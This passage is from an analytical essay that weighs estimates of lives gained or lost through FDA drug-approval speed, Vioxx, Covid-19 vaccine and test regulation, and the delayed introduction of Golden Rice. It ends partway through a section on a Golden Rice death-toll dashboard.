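Philipson and colleagues estimated when the FDA would have approved each drug without the law. For each of the 284 drugs they had sales figures for, they projected sales over fifteen years under patent and fifteen years after it. They then shifted those sales later by the estimated delay. Economists value a benefit less the later it arrives, here by 3 percent a year, so the delayed sales are worth less. The difference between the two totals is the value of the extra speed.

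By this method, companies gained about $11 billion. Patients gained $7 billion to $19 billion in consumer surplus (the measure Peltzman used), depending on how much of a drug's value its maker can capture through the price. The total gain was $18 billion to $31 billion. The paper values a life-year at $100,000, and so reports that the law saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years.

That figure is a sum of money converted into life-years, not a count of patients who lived longer, and more than half of the low estimate is company profit. At the paper's alternative value of $300,000 per life-year, the gain falls to between 60,000 and 103,000 life-years. The method has the same weakness as Peltzman's, since it infers a drug's worth from its sales.

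The estimate is probably too low in one respect. It assumes that a delayed drug still gets its full thirty years of sales, only later, so a year's delay reduces its value by only 3 percent. But a patient who dies during that year gains nothing from an extra year of sales thirty years later. The paper's percentages imply that the law brought sales forward by about five months on average, and getting a drug for a deadly disease to patients five months sooner can prevent many deaths.

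To estimate the harm from faster approval, Philipson and colleagues looked at nine drugs that companies had submitted under the law and later withdrew for safety reasons. They assumed that the FDA would never have approved any of these drugs without the law, and that none of them had done any good. The FDA's database of suspected drug reactions contained 3,252 deaths linked to the nine drugs. They put the loss from those deaths at about 55,600 life-years, which they call an extreme upper bound.

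The assumptions about blame are indeed extreme, but the count of deaths is incomplete. Patients and doctors do not have to report reactions to the database, and companies must report only those they learn of. For some kinds of drug, more than nine in ten reactions go unreported, so the estimate cannot be an upper bound on deaths. The paper also found that companies had withdrawn 2 to 3 percent of new drugs both before and after the law, but it notes that withdrawals are so rare that the comparison could easily miss a real change.

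### Vioxx

One of the nine drugs was Vioxx, which Merck began selling in 1999 for arthritis pain. Merck withdrew it in September 2004, when a trial of a possible new use showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA's database linked it to 1,349 deaths.

In 2024 the political scientist Samuel DeCanio replaced that number with one based on epidemiology. David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, had led a study of Californians enrolled with the health provider Kaiser Permanente. The researchers compared heart attacks among members taking Vioxx with those among members taking other painkillers, then scaled up the difference using the number of Vioxx prescriptions nationwide. They estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks, of which 44 percent were fatal. That gives 38,720 to 61,600 deaths, at least 28 times as many as in the database.

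Philipson and colleagues had estimated that each Vioxx death meant an average loss of 16.2 years of life, from which DeCanio calculated a total loss of 627,000 to 998,000 life-years. He valued these at $32 billion to $232 billion. He subtracted this from $31 billion, the highest estimate of the law's benefits, and got a net loss of $1 billion to $201 billion. The low end of that range understates the loss, because it discounts the deaths at 9 percent a year and the benefits at only 3 percent. If both are discounted at 3 percent, the smallest loss is about $18 billion.

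Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, dismissed Graham's estimate at the time because it came from a mathematical model. "These are not real deaths," she said. Critics of the FDA hear the same objection to their own estimates, and it is no better when an FDA official makes it. A model's inputs can still be wrong, and the assumption that 44 percent of the heart attacks were fatal has a large effect on the result. DeCanio's total also doesn't subtract the deaths Vioxx prevented. Vioxx was easier on the stomach than older painkillers, and subtracting the ulcer deaths it prevented would probably reduce the toll without coming close to eliminating it.

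A more serious difficulty is that the law may not have been to blame. DeCanio concedes that the FDA might have approved Vioxx without it. The law's deadline may have contributed, since CTV News lists Vioxx among the drugs that the FDA approved just before their deadlines. DeCanio also writes that Merck understood the heart problem before approval. If so, reviewers with more time might have found it. But the decisive evidence came from large trials that finished after the drug was on sale, and a few more months spent reviewing the original application would not have produced it.

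If a slower FDA would have approved Vioxx later, and Merck would still have withdrawn it in September 2004, then the law caused only the deaths from the extra months of sales. The table shows how much this matters, assuming that use was spread evenly over the drug's 64 months on the market.

| Without the law, the FDA would have | Deaths due to the law | Life-years lost |
|---|---|---|
| never approved Vioxx | 38,720–61,600 | 627,000–998,000 |
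| approved it a year later | 7,300–11,600 | 118,000–187,000 |
| approved it five months later | 3,000–4,800 | 49,000–78,000 |

If the FDA would have rejected the drug without the law, the law did far more harm than good. If the FDA would have approved it five months later, the law's benefits well exceed its harms when a life-year is valued at $100,000 and roughly equal them at $300,000. If approval would have come a year later, the result depends on which of those values is used. A short delay seems more plausible than a rejection, because the law changed the FDA's speed and not its standard for approval. If doctors needed five years of use to discover the danger, regardless of when sales began, a delay would only have moved the same deaths to later years.

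So the law probably did more good than harm, although neither Philipson's estimate nor DeCanio's can show by how much. DeCanio is more convincing on his general point that one mistake about a widely used drug can cancel the gains from years of good decisions. Anyone who looks only at years without such a mistake will therefore underestimate the value of caution.

### Did the deadlines lead to worse decisions?

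Vioxx is one case, but Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues looked for a pattern across many drugs. According to Harvard Magazine, they used the approval times of new drugs reviewed between 1950 and 2004. After 1992, approvals began to bunch in the two months before a deadline. The team then checked which drugs later had problems, such as being withdrawn by the maker or receiving a "black box" warning, the FDA's most severe.

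KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that 14 of the 97 drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later needed a black box warning or left the market for safety reasons. Of the other 216, 7 did. If the first group had been as safe as the second, about 3 of its drugs would have had these problems, so approval just before a deadline was associated with roughly 11 extra cases in a little over a decade. Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that drugs rushed through before a deadline were two to three times as likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons.

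The FDA disputed the result and published its own figures, which showed somewhat more withdrawals among these drugs, though the difference was not statistically significant. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, said it would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse. Carpenter's team rechecked its statistics and stood by them.

Another possible explanation is that reviewers spend longest on drugs with doubtful evidence, so those drugs tend to be approved near the deadline and would have caused more problems anyway. The team checked that drugs approved near a deadline had not been riskier to begin with, though such a check can't account for everything a reviewer sees in a file. Carpenter said that nobody could point to a single drug and claim that two more months of review would have made the difference.

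Carpenter's result, if correct, suggests that safety problems arise when reviewers reach a fixed deadline with unresolved doubts. It does not show that fast reviews are dangerous, because a drug approved in the twelfth month has had more scrutiny than one approved in the fifth. Congress could reduce the problem by loosening the deadlines while keeping the fees and the extra staff, and Carpenter argued for relying less on deadlines.

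In *Pharmaceutical Policy Change and the Safety of New Drugs* (Olson, 2002), the economist Mary Olson used reports of adverse reactions to study whether faster review had made new drugs less safe. In *The risk we bear* (Olson, 2008), she examined the same question for drugs approved between 1990 and 2001, adjusting for how widely doctors prescribed each drug, how new it was, who took it, and whether patients abroad had it first. Faster review was associated with an increase in serious reactions, including an 11 percent increase in deaths. Once she had allowed for speed, the fees made little further difference, which is evidence against the theory that reviewers were lenient with the companies that paid them.

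Like Philipson, Olson relied on reports sent to the FDA, but under-reporting does less damage to her comparison. If doctors report one reaction in twenty for every drug, the totals are far too low, but the ratio between two drugs is still right. A bigger worry is that the FDA hurries drugs that meet an urgent need, and these are often new kinds of molecule with more side effects. She adjusted for novelty, but only as well as her measures of it allowed. Her study also measures only harm. A drug for AIDS or cancer can cause more deaths from side effects than an older drug and still save many more patients than it kills.

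Other evidence is consistent with this but inconclusive. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* argues that researchers should track warnings rather than withdrawals, because withdrawals are rare and can happen for reasons other than safety. Wolfe (2014), in *Does $760m a year of industry funding affect the FDA's drug approval process?*, discusses research that found more new black box warnings and safety withdrawals after the law. That could mean drugs had become more dangerous, or the FDA had become quicker to warn about them.

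### Americans now get drugs first

Wardell and Lasagna had found that British patients got new drugs years before American patients did. That lag has since reversed. *Data Driven Insights*, by Friends of Cancer Research, a group that campaigns for better access to cancer treatment, describes 23 cancer drugs that both American and European regulators approved between 2003 and 2010. All 23 reached American patients first, and the American reviews were six months shorter on average. When the group extended its comparison to 2016, 97 percent of the drugs that both regulators approved were available first in the United States.

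The FDA was faster for new drugs overall, not just for cancer drugs. For new drugs approved between 2011 and 2015, its median review took 306 days, compared with 383 at the European Medicines Agency. Review speed is only part of the reason Americans get drugs first. Companies also tend to apply first in the United States, where prices are highest.

Critics of the FDA have lost their best evidence from the 1970s, because they can now point to far fewer drugs that patients abroad have and Americans lack. American patients may still die waiting for drugs, since the FDA and foreign regulators can both be too slow. But to show this, critics have to compare the FDA with a hypothetical system, which is much harder than comparing it with Britain's.

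A country that ends its drug lag also loses some of the warning it used to get from other countries' experience. When practolol was in use in Britain but not in America, it was British patients who found out that it could blind people. Americans now more often take a drug before anyone else has used it outside trials. *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (Grabowski 2008) treated the American launch lag as a possible influence on serious reactions, separate from the FDA's review time.

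### Trials take longer than reviews

The user-fee law shortened the wait after a company had finished its trials, but most of the wait is for the trials themselves. Philipson and Sun (2007), in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, put the time for human trials and review together at 6.6 to 13 years. A new drug usually goes first to a few dozen healthy volunteers, then to a hundred or so patients, and finally to more than a thousand, to test whether it works and detect rarer side effects. An ordinary review now takes ten to twelve months, so even without that step patients would still wait many years for most new drugs.

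Trial time therefore matters more than review time for the claim that regulation kills, but it is also much harder to blame on regulation. The FDA can hire more people to shorten its review queue without losing any information about the drugs. Shortening trials is different because they show which drugs are good and which are bad. Philipson and Sun report that only 8 percent of the drugs for which companies seek permission to start human trials are ever approved. Releasing all of them early would give patients the successful 8 percent sooner, along with the 92 percent that would have failed or been abandoned. Companies would also run many of the trials even if regulators didn't require them, to persuade doctors and insurers.

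The FDA can shorten this stage through accelerated approval, which it introduced in 1992 under pressure from people with AIDS. This lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease before proving that patients live longer or feel better. The company must first show that the drug produces an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour or less virus in the blood, that is reasonably likely to predict such a benefit. It must then run further trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if they fail.

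HIV drugs show how many lives faster approval can save. In late 1995 and early 1996, the FDA used accelerated approval for the first protease inhibitors, a powerful new type of HIV drug. American AIDS deaths fell from about 50,000 in 1995 to about 22,000 in 1997. The new drug combinations were not the only cause, but if they had come a year later, well over 10,000 more people would probably have died. This example supports the critics better than most of the ones they use, although it also shows the FDA acting quickly.

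Faster approval can leave ineffective drugs on the market for years. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023, so for twelve years pregnant women took injections that probably did nothing for them. Congress responded to such cases in December 2022 by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and by making withdrawal easier. These changes matter because accelerated approval saves time safely only if the follow-up trials are finished, and Hilzenrath found that many were running late.

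### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the FDA, under Commissioner Marty Makary, announced a much faster review for drugs that served what it called national priorities. A drug given a voucher was supposed to get a decision in one or two months instead of ten to twelve. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that the agency awarded 22 vouchers and had approved 12 of the drugs by November 2026, several at least eight months sooner than usual.

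Like the 1992 user-fee law, the vouchers left the formal standard of evidence unchanged. But that law had paid for more reviewers, whereas the vouchers mostly moved chosen drugs to the front of the queue. Critics suspected that the government was favouring companies that had agreed to President Trump's demands, such as price cuts. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, said the timetable was almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to *DIA*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

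It is too early to say whether the fast reviews let through a dangerous drug, since Vioxx was on sale for five years before it was withdrawn. The benefits are easier to judge, and for several of the drugs they look small. One was a higher dose of Wegovy, a weight-loss drug already on sale, and another was the first pill in a class of cholesterol drugs already available by injection. Some people will prefer a pill or need the higher dose, but few are likely to have died because they lacked either. The drug with the strongest claim to save lives quickly was daraxonrasib, for advanced pancreatic cancer. It had a voucher, but McGovern reports that its review took about as long as the FDA's existing methods typically take for breakthrough cancer drugs.

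The programme's future is uncertain. Makary resigned in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. On 12 November Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme, but the health department, which oversees the FDA, says it is continuing. FDA career scientists again decide how quickly to review the nine drugs still in it.

Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reports that the FDA also appears to have paused publishing the letters that explain why it rejected a drug. Without these letters, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a delay came from needless caution or from a real gap in the company's evidence. Makary's acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, has also resigned, effective 4 December. Sara Brenner will take over as acting commissioner, according to Bascom and Cooper (2026) in *HHS names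 new acting FDA commissioner*.

Other changes in 2026 deal with the longer part of the wait. In June the FDA proposed a pilot scheme to get new drugs into their first human trials sooner. It also clarified how much manufacturing data a company needs before such a trial, because some companies had been submitting more than the rules required. The agency estimates that preparing only the necessary data can save a company 6 to 12 months. That is about as much time as a voucher saved, and it is available to any company that had been doing the unnecessary work. Patients lose no protection, because the FDA never needed the extra data at that stage. In October the agency began work on a new framework for rare diseases, which would match the evidence it demands to what a company can realistically gather from a small number of patients.

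## Did caution over Covid-19 vaccines and tests cost lives?

The FDA took about three weeks to review each of the first Covid-19 vaccines, compared with ten to twelve months for an ordinary drug. Critics still said the delay was killing people, and this time the deaths were easy to see, because more than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of the disease during the reviews. But the charge covers several decisions, and the evidence is much stronger against some than others.

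### From design to authorisation

Moderna settled the design of its vaccine on 13 January 2020 and gave the first dose to a volunteer 63 days later. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech gave their first dose in April. Both vaccines entered large trials, each with at least 30,000 people, on 27 July. The table gives the length of each later stage in days.

| Stage | Pfizer | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
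| First human dose to start of large trial | 95 | 133 |
| Start of large trial to first result | 105 | 112 |
| First result to application | 11 | 14 |
| FDA review | 21 | 18 |
| Total | 232 | 277 |

Trials therefore took most of the time, and they were already unusually quick. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how companies overlapped the phases of human trials with one another and with animal studies.

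In October 2020 the FDA added a rule that it would authorise a vaccine for emergency use only once at least half the people in the trial were two months past their final dose. In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, Krause and Gruber (2020), two of the agency's vaccine officials, explained that side effects generally start within six weeks of vaccination and that protection might begin to fade in the second month. The agency usually wants six months of safety data for a full licence. The rule made authorisation before the presidential election unlikely, according to CBS News' *FDA issues new vaccine guidance that pushes approval past election*.

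Pfizer announced its first result on 9 November but had to wait for the safety data before applying on 20 November, so the rule delayed its application by at least 11 days. The delay may have been longer, because Pfizer had planned to look at its results after only 32 people in the trial had fallen ill. It dropped that plan in late October after talks with the FDA, and left swabs from sick volunteers untested in storage for several days. Without the rule, it might have applied three or four weeks earlier.

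### What was a week worth?

Suppose the FDA had authorised the vaccines a week earlier and every later stage, including manufacturing, had also moved forward a week. Each vaccinated person would have gained one extra week of protection. Yamana, Galanti and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of COVID-19 vaccination in the US*, give a total of 250,000 reported deaths between mid-December 2020 and early June 2021, or about 10,200 a week. By the end of September, 83 percent of Americans aged 65 or over were fully vaccinated, according to Steele, Couture and colleagues (2022), in *Estimated Number of COVID-19 Infections, Hospitalizations, and Deaths Prevented Among Vaccinated Persons*. If the vaccines prevented 90 percent of deaths, the extra week would have saved:

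*10,200 × 0.83 × 0.9 ≈ 7,600 lives*

This figure is probably a little high, because deaths peaked in January, before most older people were protected. Published models of the whole campaign are consistent with it but vary widely. Steele and colleagues estimated that vaccination had prevented 27,000 American deaths by the end of May, an average of 1,100 a week, counting only deaths prevented among vaccinated people. *Estimating COVID-19 Infections, Hospitalizations, and Deaths Following the US Vaccination Campaigns* put the number at 241,000 by the end of June, or 8,400 a week. Yamana's team estimated 123,000 by early June, but their range ran from well below zero to 403,000. Their central estimate shows no benefit over those months if Americans would have been careful enough to cut transmission by a tenth had there been no vaccine.

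Global estimates differ even more. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, or 19.8 million after allowing for deaths that countries failed to record as Covid-19. A team led by the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis estimated that they prevented 2.5 million between 2020 and 2024, according to the Washington Times (2025). Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026) explain in *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* that most of the lower estimates leave out people whom vaccination protected indirectly, by slowing the spread, and rely on official counts that miss many deaths in poor countries. They also concede that Watson's model, which they used themselves, assumes that people and governments would have behaved the same way without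 a vaccine.

The limited supply of vaccine matters at least as much as the choice of model. The American government had ordered doses in advance, so factories were running before the FDA decided. An earlier decision would have released the doses already in stock, about 3 million in the first shipment, but would not have started production sooner. Steele and colleagues' figures imply that Covid-19 killed about 13 in every 100,000 older Americans in an average week. Protecting 3 million of them for one more week would have saved about 350 lives, or about 800 at the January peak.

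| What moves forward by a week | Lives saved | Lives saved if scaled down to the 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The whole campaign, including manufacturing | 7,600 | 960–1,300 |
| Only the first 3 million doses | 350–800 | 45–140 |

The figures in the last column are rough. They scale down the American figures by the ratio of the 2025 estimate to Watson's, which probably reduces them too much, because the United States recorded most of its Covid-19 deaths.

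The United States falls between the two rows. According to Craven (2021), in *GAO*, companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January, less than a third of what they owed by the end of March. But states had given people only about half of those doses, so an earlier start would also have let them get through the slow first weeks sooner. Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the FDA did. By this reckoning, the nine-day delay led to between 450 and 9,800 American deaths. The lower part of that range is more likely, because supply limited vaccination for most of the winter.

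Elsewhere, drug regulators had little to do with the worst delays. *Estimating the impact of implementation and timing of the COVID-19 vaccination programme* found that Brazil could have saved another 47,000 people over 60 if its government had begun vaccinating earlier. Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccination would have prevented 45 percent more deaths in low-income countries if enough doses had arrived to cover a fifth of the population.

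### Mulligan's trillion dollars

In *Peltzman Revisited*, Casey Mulligan (2021), a Chicago economist who had worked in the Trump White House, estimated what it would have cost the United States to get the vaccines six months later. His simpler method multiplies the 250,000 deaths expected in six months by 90 percent effectiveness and by $2.1 million per life, which gives $470 billion. He lowered the value per life from the usual American figure of about $10 million because most of the dead were old or ill.

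His preferred method adds the cost of everything people gave up to avoid infection, such as work, schooling and medical appointments. He started from an estimate that a full shutdown would cost $4.3 trillion over six months and cut private output by about 25 percent. He then assumed that a vaccine would raise output by 3, 5 or 10 percent, and scaled the cost to match. The total is $0.68 trillion to $2.05 trillion. Depending on the case, about 60 to 90 percent of that comes from the assumed gain in output and the rest from deaths.

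Mulligan is right that a count of deaths misses much of the harm. He also points out that people who cannot get a regulated product turn to untested substitutes. Schools, for example, closed without having to prove that closure was safe or effective, and many districts reopened only once teachers could be vaccinated. But he uses six months as a unit of measurement, while the FDA's follow-up rule and review together took several weeks, so the relevant share of his total is much smaller. He also assumes that a late approval delays manufacturing by the same amount, which was not true of factories that were already running. His calculation is better evidence for the decision to speed up the vaccines in 2020 than for the claim that the FDA should have gone even faster.

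### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease in daily life, as in an ordinary vaccine trial. A hundred people can then show within weeks what would otherwise take tens of thousands of people and several months. More than 30,000 people offered to take part through the campaign group 1Day Sooner. The risk to a healthy person in their twenties was small, and society lets people take larger risks for less benefit. Some supporters argued that such trials could have brought the vaccines forward by four months and saved hundreds of thousands of American lives.

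It is hard to believe that vaccination could have started four months earlier. That would have been about 11 August 2020, before anyone in Pfizer's large trial had received a second dose, and the FDA would have had to rely on safety data from a few hundred people. A challenge trial can show whether a vaccine protects healthy young adults, but it includes far too few people to detect uncommon side effects and cannot ethically include the frail and elderly, who accounted for most of the deaths.

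A smaller time saving was possible. A challenge trial takes about eight weeks to give volunteers two doses, wait for immunity, infect them and watch them for two weeks. Pfizer's large trial took fifteen weeks to produce a result, so a challenge trial started on the same day would have shown that the vaccine worked about seven weeks sooner. The two months of safety data that the FDA required would still not have been ready until mid-November, so patients would have gained almost nothing unless the FDA had also relaxed that requirement.

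Researchers also needed a purified strain of the virus and a safe dose. The British government announced funding for a challenge study in October 2020, and a team led by Imperial College London infected its first volunteer in March 2021. At the same pace, a programme begun in mid-March 2020 would have infected its first volunteer at the end of July, and would still have had to test the vaccine. The British study gave the virus to 36 unvaccinated people aged 18 to 29. About half became infected and none fell seriously ill. The study did not test a vaccine, but it showed how infection develops from the first hours and produced useful evidence about home tests.

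### Home tests

The FDA's caution over tests is harder to defend. In February 2020, when the government's test kits were faulty, university and commercial laboratories had working tests that FDA rules stopped them from using. The agency did not authorise a home test for sale without a prescription until 15 December 2020. By the following spring, Germans could buy rapid tests in supermarkets and everyone in England could have two a week free, while in America they remained scarce and expensive.

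*The Invisible Graveyard is Invisible No More* quotes Michael Mina, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, who said that the FDA was "inadvertently killing people". Vivek Murthy, soon to be surgeon general, agreed that it had been too conservative. They argued that the FDA was judging home tests as if doctors would use them to diagnose patients. Rapid tests miss many infections that a laboratory test would find, but mostly when people carry little live virus. A person who tests twice a week is trying to find out whether they are infectious. The British challenge study later suggested that testing this often could catch an infection before the person had produced most of their infectious virus.

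The FDA had some reason to worry about quality. The maker of the first non-prescription test recalled about 2 million kits in 2021 because they gave too many false positives. People with a false negative may also visit relatives they would otherwise have avoided. But the alternative for most Americans was no test. The economist John Cochrane, whom Mulligan quotes, noted that shops could sell a thermometer to detect a Covid-19 fever but nothing more effective.

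Nobody has a good estimate of how many lives cheap tests would have saved, because tests help only if people who test positive stay at home. In Liverpool, where the army helped offer rapid tests to everyone in late 2020, hospital admissions fell by about a quarter compared with similar places. Covid-19 killed more than 10,000 people a week in the United States that winter, so even a fraction of that effect across the country would have saved thousands of lives.

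### One dose or two?

On 30 December 2020, Britain decided to give as many people as possible a first dose and to delay the second for up to twelve weeks. The FDA kept to the three or four weeks used in the trials and called any change premature. When doses are scarce, the arithmetic is simple. Ten million doses can give 5 million people two doses or 10 million people one, so spreading them out protects more people whenever

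*protection from one dose > ½ × protection from two doses*

Two doses of Pfizer's vaccine prevented 95 percent of illness in its trial, so giving one dose each to twice as many people would prevent more illness if a single dose prevented more than 47.5 percent. In the trial, the vaccine prevented 52 percent of illness between the first and second doses, but that figure included the first days, before the vaccine could work. British advisers excluded those days and got about 90 percent.

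The FDA correctly objected that no trial had measured how long protection from one dose would last. The Delta variant later cut a single dose's protection against illness to about a third, too low to pass the test, and in May 2021 Britain shortened the gap between doses to eight weeks for people over 50. But one dose still kept most people out of hospital, and the longer gap produced a stronger immune response. Britain probably made the better choice in January and February, when doses were scarce and deaths were at their highest. The model that estimated vaccination saved 241,000 lives also estimated that vaccinating at half the pace would have led to 77,000 more deaths by the end of June, which gives some idea of how much an extra early dose was worth. By April, when Americans received about 90 million doses in a month, the choice no longer mattered much.

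### AstraZeneca and the rare clots

Britain authorised AstraZeneca's vaccine in December 2020, but the United States never did. The trials were halted in September 2020 after a volunteer developed a neurological illness. British regulators let the British trials restart within a week, and the American trial resumed about six weeks later. The American results did not come until March 2021, when the country was close to having enough of the other vaccines. That month the White House said it had 7 million unused AstraZeneca doses ready. The delay may therefore have done more harm abroad, in countries that would have used those doses.

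The same month, European doctors linked the vaccine to a rare disorder that combines blood clots with a low platelet count. It affected perhaps one recipient in 50,000, and roughly a fifth of them died. The American trial gave the vaccine to about 21,600 people. At that rate, the trial had only a 35 percent chance of producing a case, and doctors could easily have dismissed a single case as coincidence. The company would have had to vaccinate 150,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one, and watching the original volunteers for longer would not have helped.

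Regulators found the problem by monitoring millions of recipients, and the right response depended on a recipient's age and what other vaccines were available. In Britain about 80 people died of the disorder after some 25 million first doses, or about 3 per million. At the average American death rate, Covid-19 killed about 130 in every million older people each week. An older person with no other vaccine available was therefore much safer taking AstraZeneca's. For people in their twenties, the risks and benefits were close when infections were low, and in April 2021 Britain began offering under-30s a different vaccine. The United States had enough of the alternatives to avoid the problem altogether, so its caution over AstraZeneca probably caused few American deaths after March and may have prevented some.

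### Did the wait buy trust?

The FDA's main defence of its vaccine rules was that people would refuse a vaccine they thought had been rushed. Krause and Gruber warned that cutting the two months short could destroy the scientific credibility of any authorisation. According to an FDA (2020) presentation, the agency's outside advisers broadly agreed that the standard should be no lower, and some thought two months was too short. Even a contributor to the free-market site Econlib accepted that persuading a more reluctant public may take more rigorous testing.

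The public was nervous about a vaccine. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who said they would take one fell from 72 percent in May 2020 to 51 percent in September, when President Trump was promising a vaccine before the election. The share rose to 60 percent in November, after the FDA announced its rule but also after the election and the first excellent trial results, so it is unclear from the polls which of these raised confidence.

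At 350 to 7,600 deaths for each week of delay, the three-week review of Pfizer's vaccine led to between about 1,000 and 23,000 deaths. Steele and colleagues estimate that vaccination had prevented 235,000 deaths by the end of September 2021. The review would have prevented as many deaths as it caused if the trust it built raised the number of people vaccinated by 0.5 to 10 percent, depending on the weekly toll. An increase of 0.5 percent is easy to believe, but 10 percent is not, especially as a much shorter review might have reassured people nearly as well.

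Official approval seems to persuade fewer people than opinion polls would suggest. In June 2021 about three in ten unvaccinated adults said they would be more likely to get a vaccine once the FDA fully approved it. The agency fully approved Pfizer's vaccine that August, but vaccination rose only modestly, even though the Delta wave and employers' mandates were also pushing people to get vaccinated. Caution can even reduce trust. After more than a dozen European countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021, most people polled in Germany, France and Spain said it was unsafe, although regulators still judged that its benefits outweighed its risks.

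## Did opposition to Golden Rice kill children?

Golden Rice is genetically modified to make beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A can blind children and makes infections such as measles more deadly. Greenpeace and other environmental groups have campaigned against the rice for more than two decades. In 2016 over 100 Nobel laureates signed a letter condemning Greenpeace's position, and some supporters of the rice call its opponents murderers. The two best-known estimates of the harm from delay are 1.4 million years of healthy life lost in India and about 106,000 child deaths across eleven countries. Both estimates depend on assumptions about when the rice was ready and how much vitamin A it would have given a child.

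### How the rice works, and when it was ready

A rice plant makes beta-carotene in its leaves but not in its grain, because it switches off the necessary chemical reactions as the grain develops. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) explain in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* that adding two genes restarts these reactions. Beta-carotene then builds up in the grain and turns it yellow. Conventional breeding could not have achieved this.

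Ingo Potrykus, a plant scientist, and his colleagues had a prototype of Golden Rice in 1999. The next year, *Time* magazine put him on its cover with the claim that the rice could save a million children a year. The prototype contained only about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram. Greenpeace said that a two-year-old would have to eat about 3 kilograms of rice a day to get enough vitamin A, which was correct for the prototype. The World Health Organization (WHO) assumes that the body needs 12 micrograms of beta-carotene from plants to make one microgram of vitamin A. At that rate, the 4,800 micrograms of beta-carotene in 3 kilograms of the rice would provide 400 micrograms of vitamin A, a young child's daily requirement. Supporters replied that nobody expected the rice to be a child's only source of the vitamin.

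In 2005 scientists at Syngenta, the company that held the commercial rights, announced much richer lines, some with around 35 micrograms per gram. Glenn Davis Stone, an anthropologist at Washington University in St. Louis, and Dominic Glover, a rice researcher at the University of Sussex, described the breeding that followed in The Conversation. Researchers inserted the new genes into many plants. Breeders call each insertion an "event", and events differ because the genes land in different places and can disrupt the plant's own genes. The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI), in the Philippines, chose the most promising event and bred it into two popular lowland varieties. Field trials showed that the inserted genes had reduced the yield, so the breeders dropped that event and started again with another, GR2E. By 2017 trials showed that GR2E rice grew adequately, and that February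 the Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice) and IRRI applied for the first Philippine permits.

Supporters can date the rice's readiness to 2000, when there was a proof of concept, to 2005, when a line had enough beta-carotene, or to 2017, when there was a crop that farmers could use. Only the 2017 crop could have fed anyone, though regulation may have been one reason it took that long.

### A cost inferred from the delay

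The agricultural economists Wesseler and Zilberman calculated what India lost by not introducing the rice in 2002. They used an earlier study's estimate that vitamin A deficiency in India causes the loss of about 2.3 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) a year. In that study's pessimistic scenario, the rice would have prevented about 204,000 of these a year, or 9 percent. Over ten years of delay, India therefore lost about 2 million DALYs, or 1.4 million after discounting later years by 3 percent a year. Wesseler and Zilberman call these "life years", but they include years lived with blindness or illness. They also mention 71,600 child deaths a year, which must be the total from the deficiency, because that many deaths would mean far more than 204,000 lost years of life. If the rice had prevented 9 percent of them, it would have saved about 6,400 children a year.

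The paper then asks why a government would turn down such a benefit. Wesseler and Zilberman reason that officials must have seen some additional cost in approving the rice. This "perceived cost" could be a sincere fear about safety, but it could also be a fear of losing votes or funding. Since nobody can observe it directly, they calculated how large it would have to be to make waiting worthwhile:

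*smallest perceived cost = net benefit of the rice × (r + (1 − q) × h) ÷ (r + h)*

Here *r* is the discount rate, about 3 percent. They set *q*, the chance that the fears will prove groundless, at 50 percent, and *h*, the chance that the question will be settled in any given year, at 10 percent, so that a decision takes ten years on average. They valued a DALY at $500, which made the rice worth $2.76 billion to India after costs. The formula gives 61 percent of that, or $1.7 billion, equivalent to $199 million a year for ten years. They describe this as an indicator of the economic power of the opposition.

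But none of these inputs measures the opposition, as a survey of officials, a count of protests or an estimate of lobbying spending might. Wesseler and Zilberman started from India not having the rice, assumed that the government was holding it back, and calculated how strong its reasons must have been. If they had valued a DALY at $1,000, their estimate of the perceived cost would have doubled without anyone in India behaving differently. And if the rice was delayed because there was no seed to approve, the true perceived cost could have been zero, but the formula would still give $1.7 billion.

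The estimate of 1.4 million DALYs lost depends on the starting date, though not on this part of the model. The paper assumes that the rice was available in 2002, three years before the richer lines existed. The same method gives a loss of about 470,000 DALYs by 2012 if India could first have introduced the rice in 2009, and no loss by then if the rice wasn't ready until after 2012.

In *Golden Rice*, a reply to critics, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) said they chose 2002 because experienced breeders and genetic engineers had expected the rice to be ready by then. They blamed regulation for the delay. That may be partly right, but developers of a new technology are often too optimistic, and removing the regulations would not have increased the prototype's beta-carotene content.

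### How 106,000 deaths become 40,000

*Golden Rice Delay Dashboard* (Olvera, 2026) gives the larger death toll. It attributes about 106,000 child deaths between 2006 and 2024 to the campaign against the rice, with a range of 71,000 to 141,000. India accounts for 79,000 of the 106,000. Olvera published the full code and asked for corrections, so anyone can check the estimate and test other inputs.

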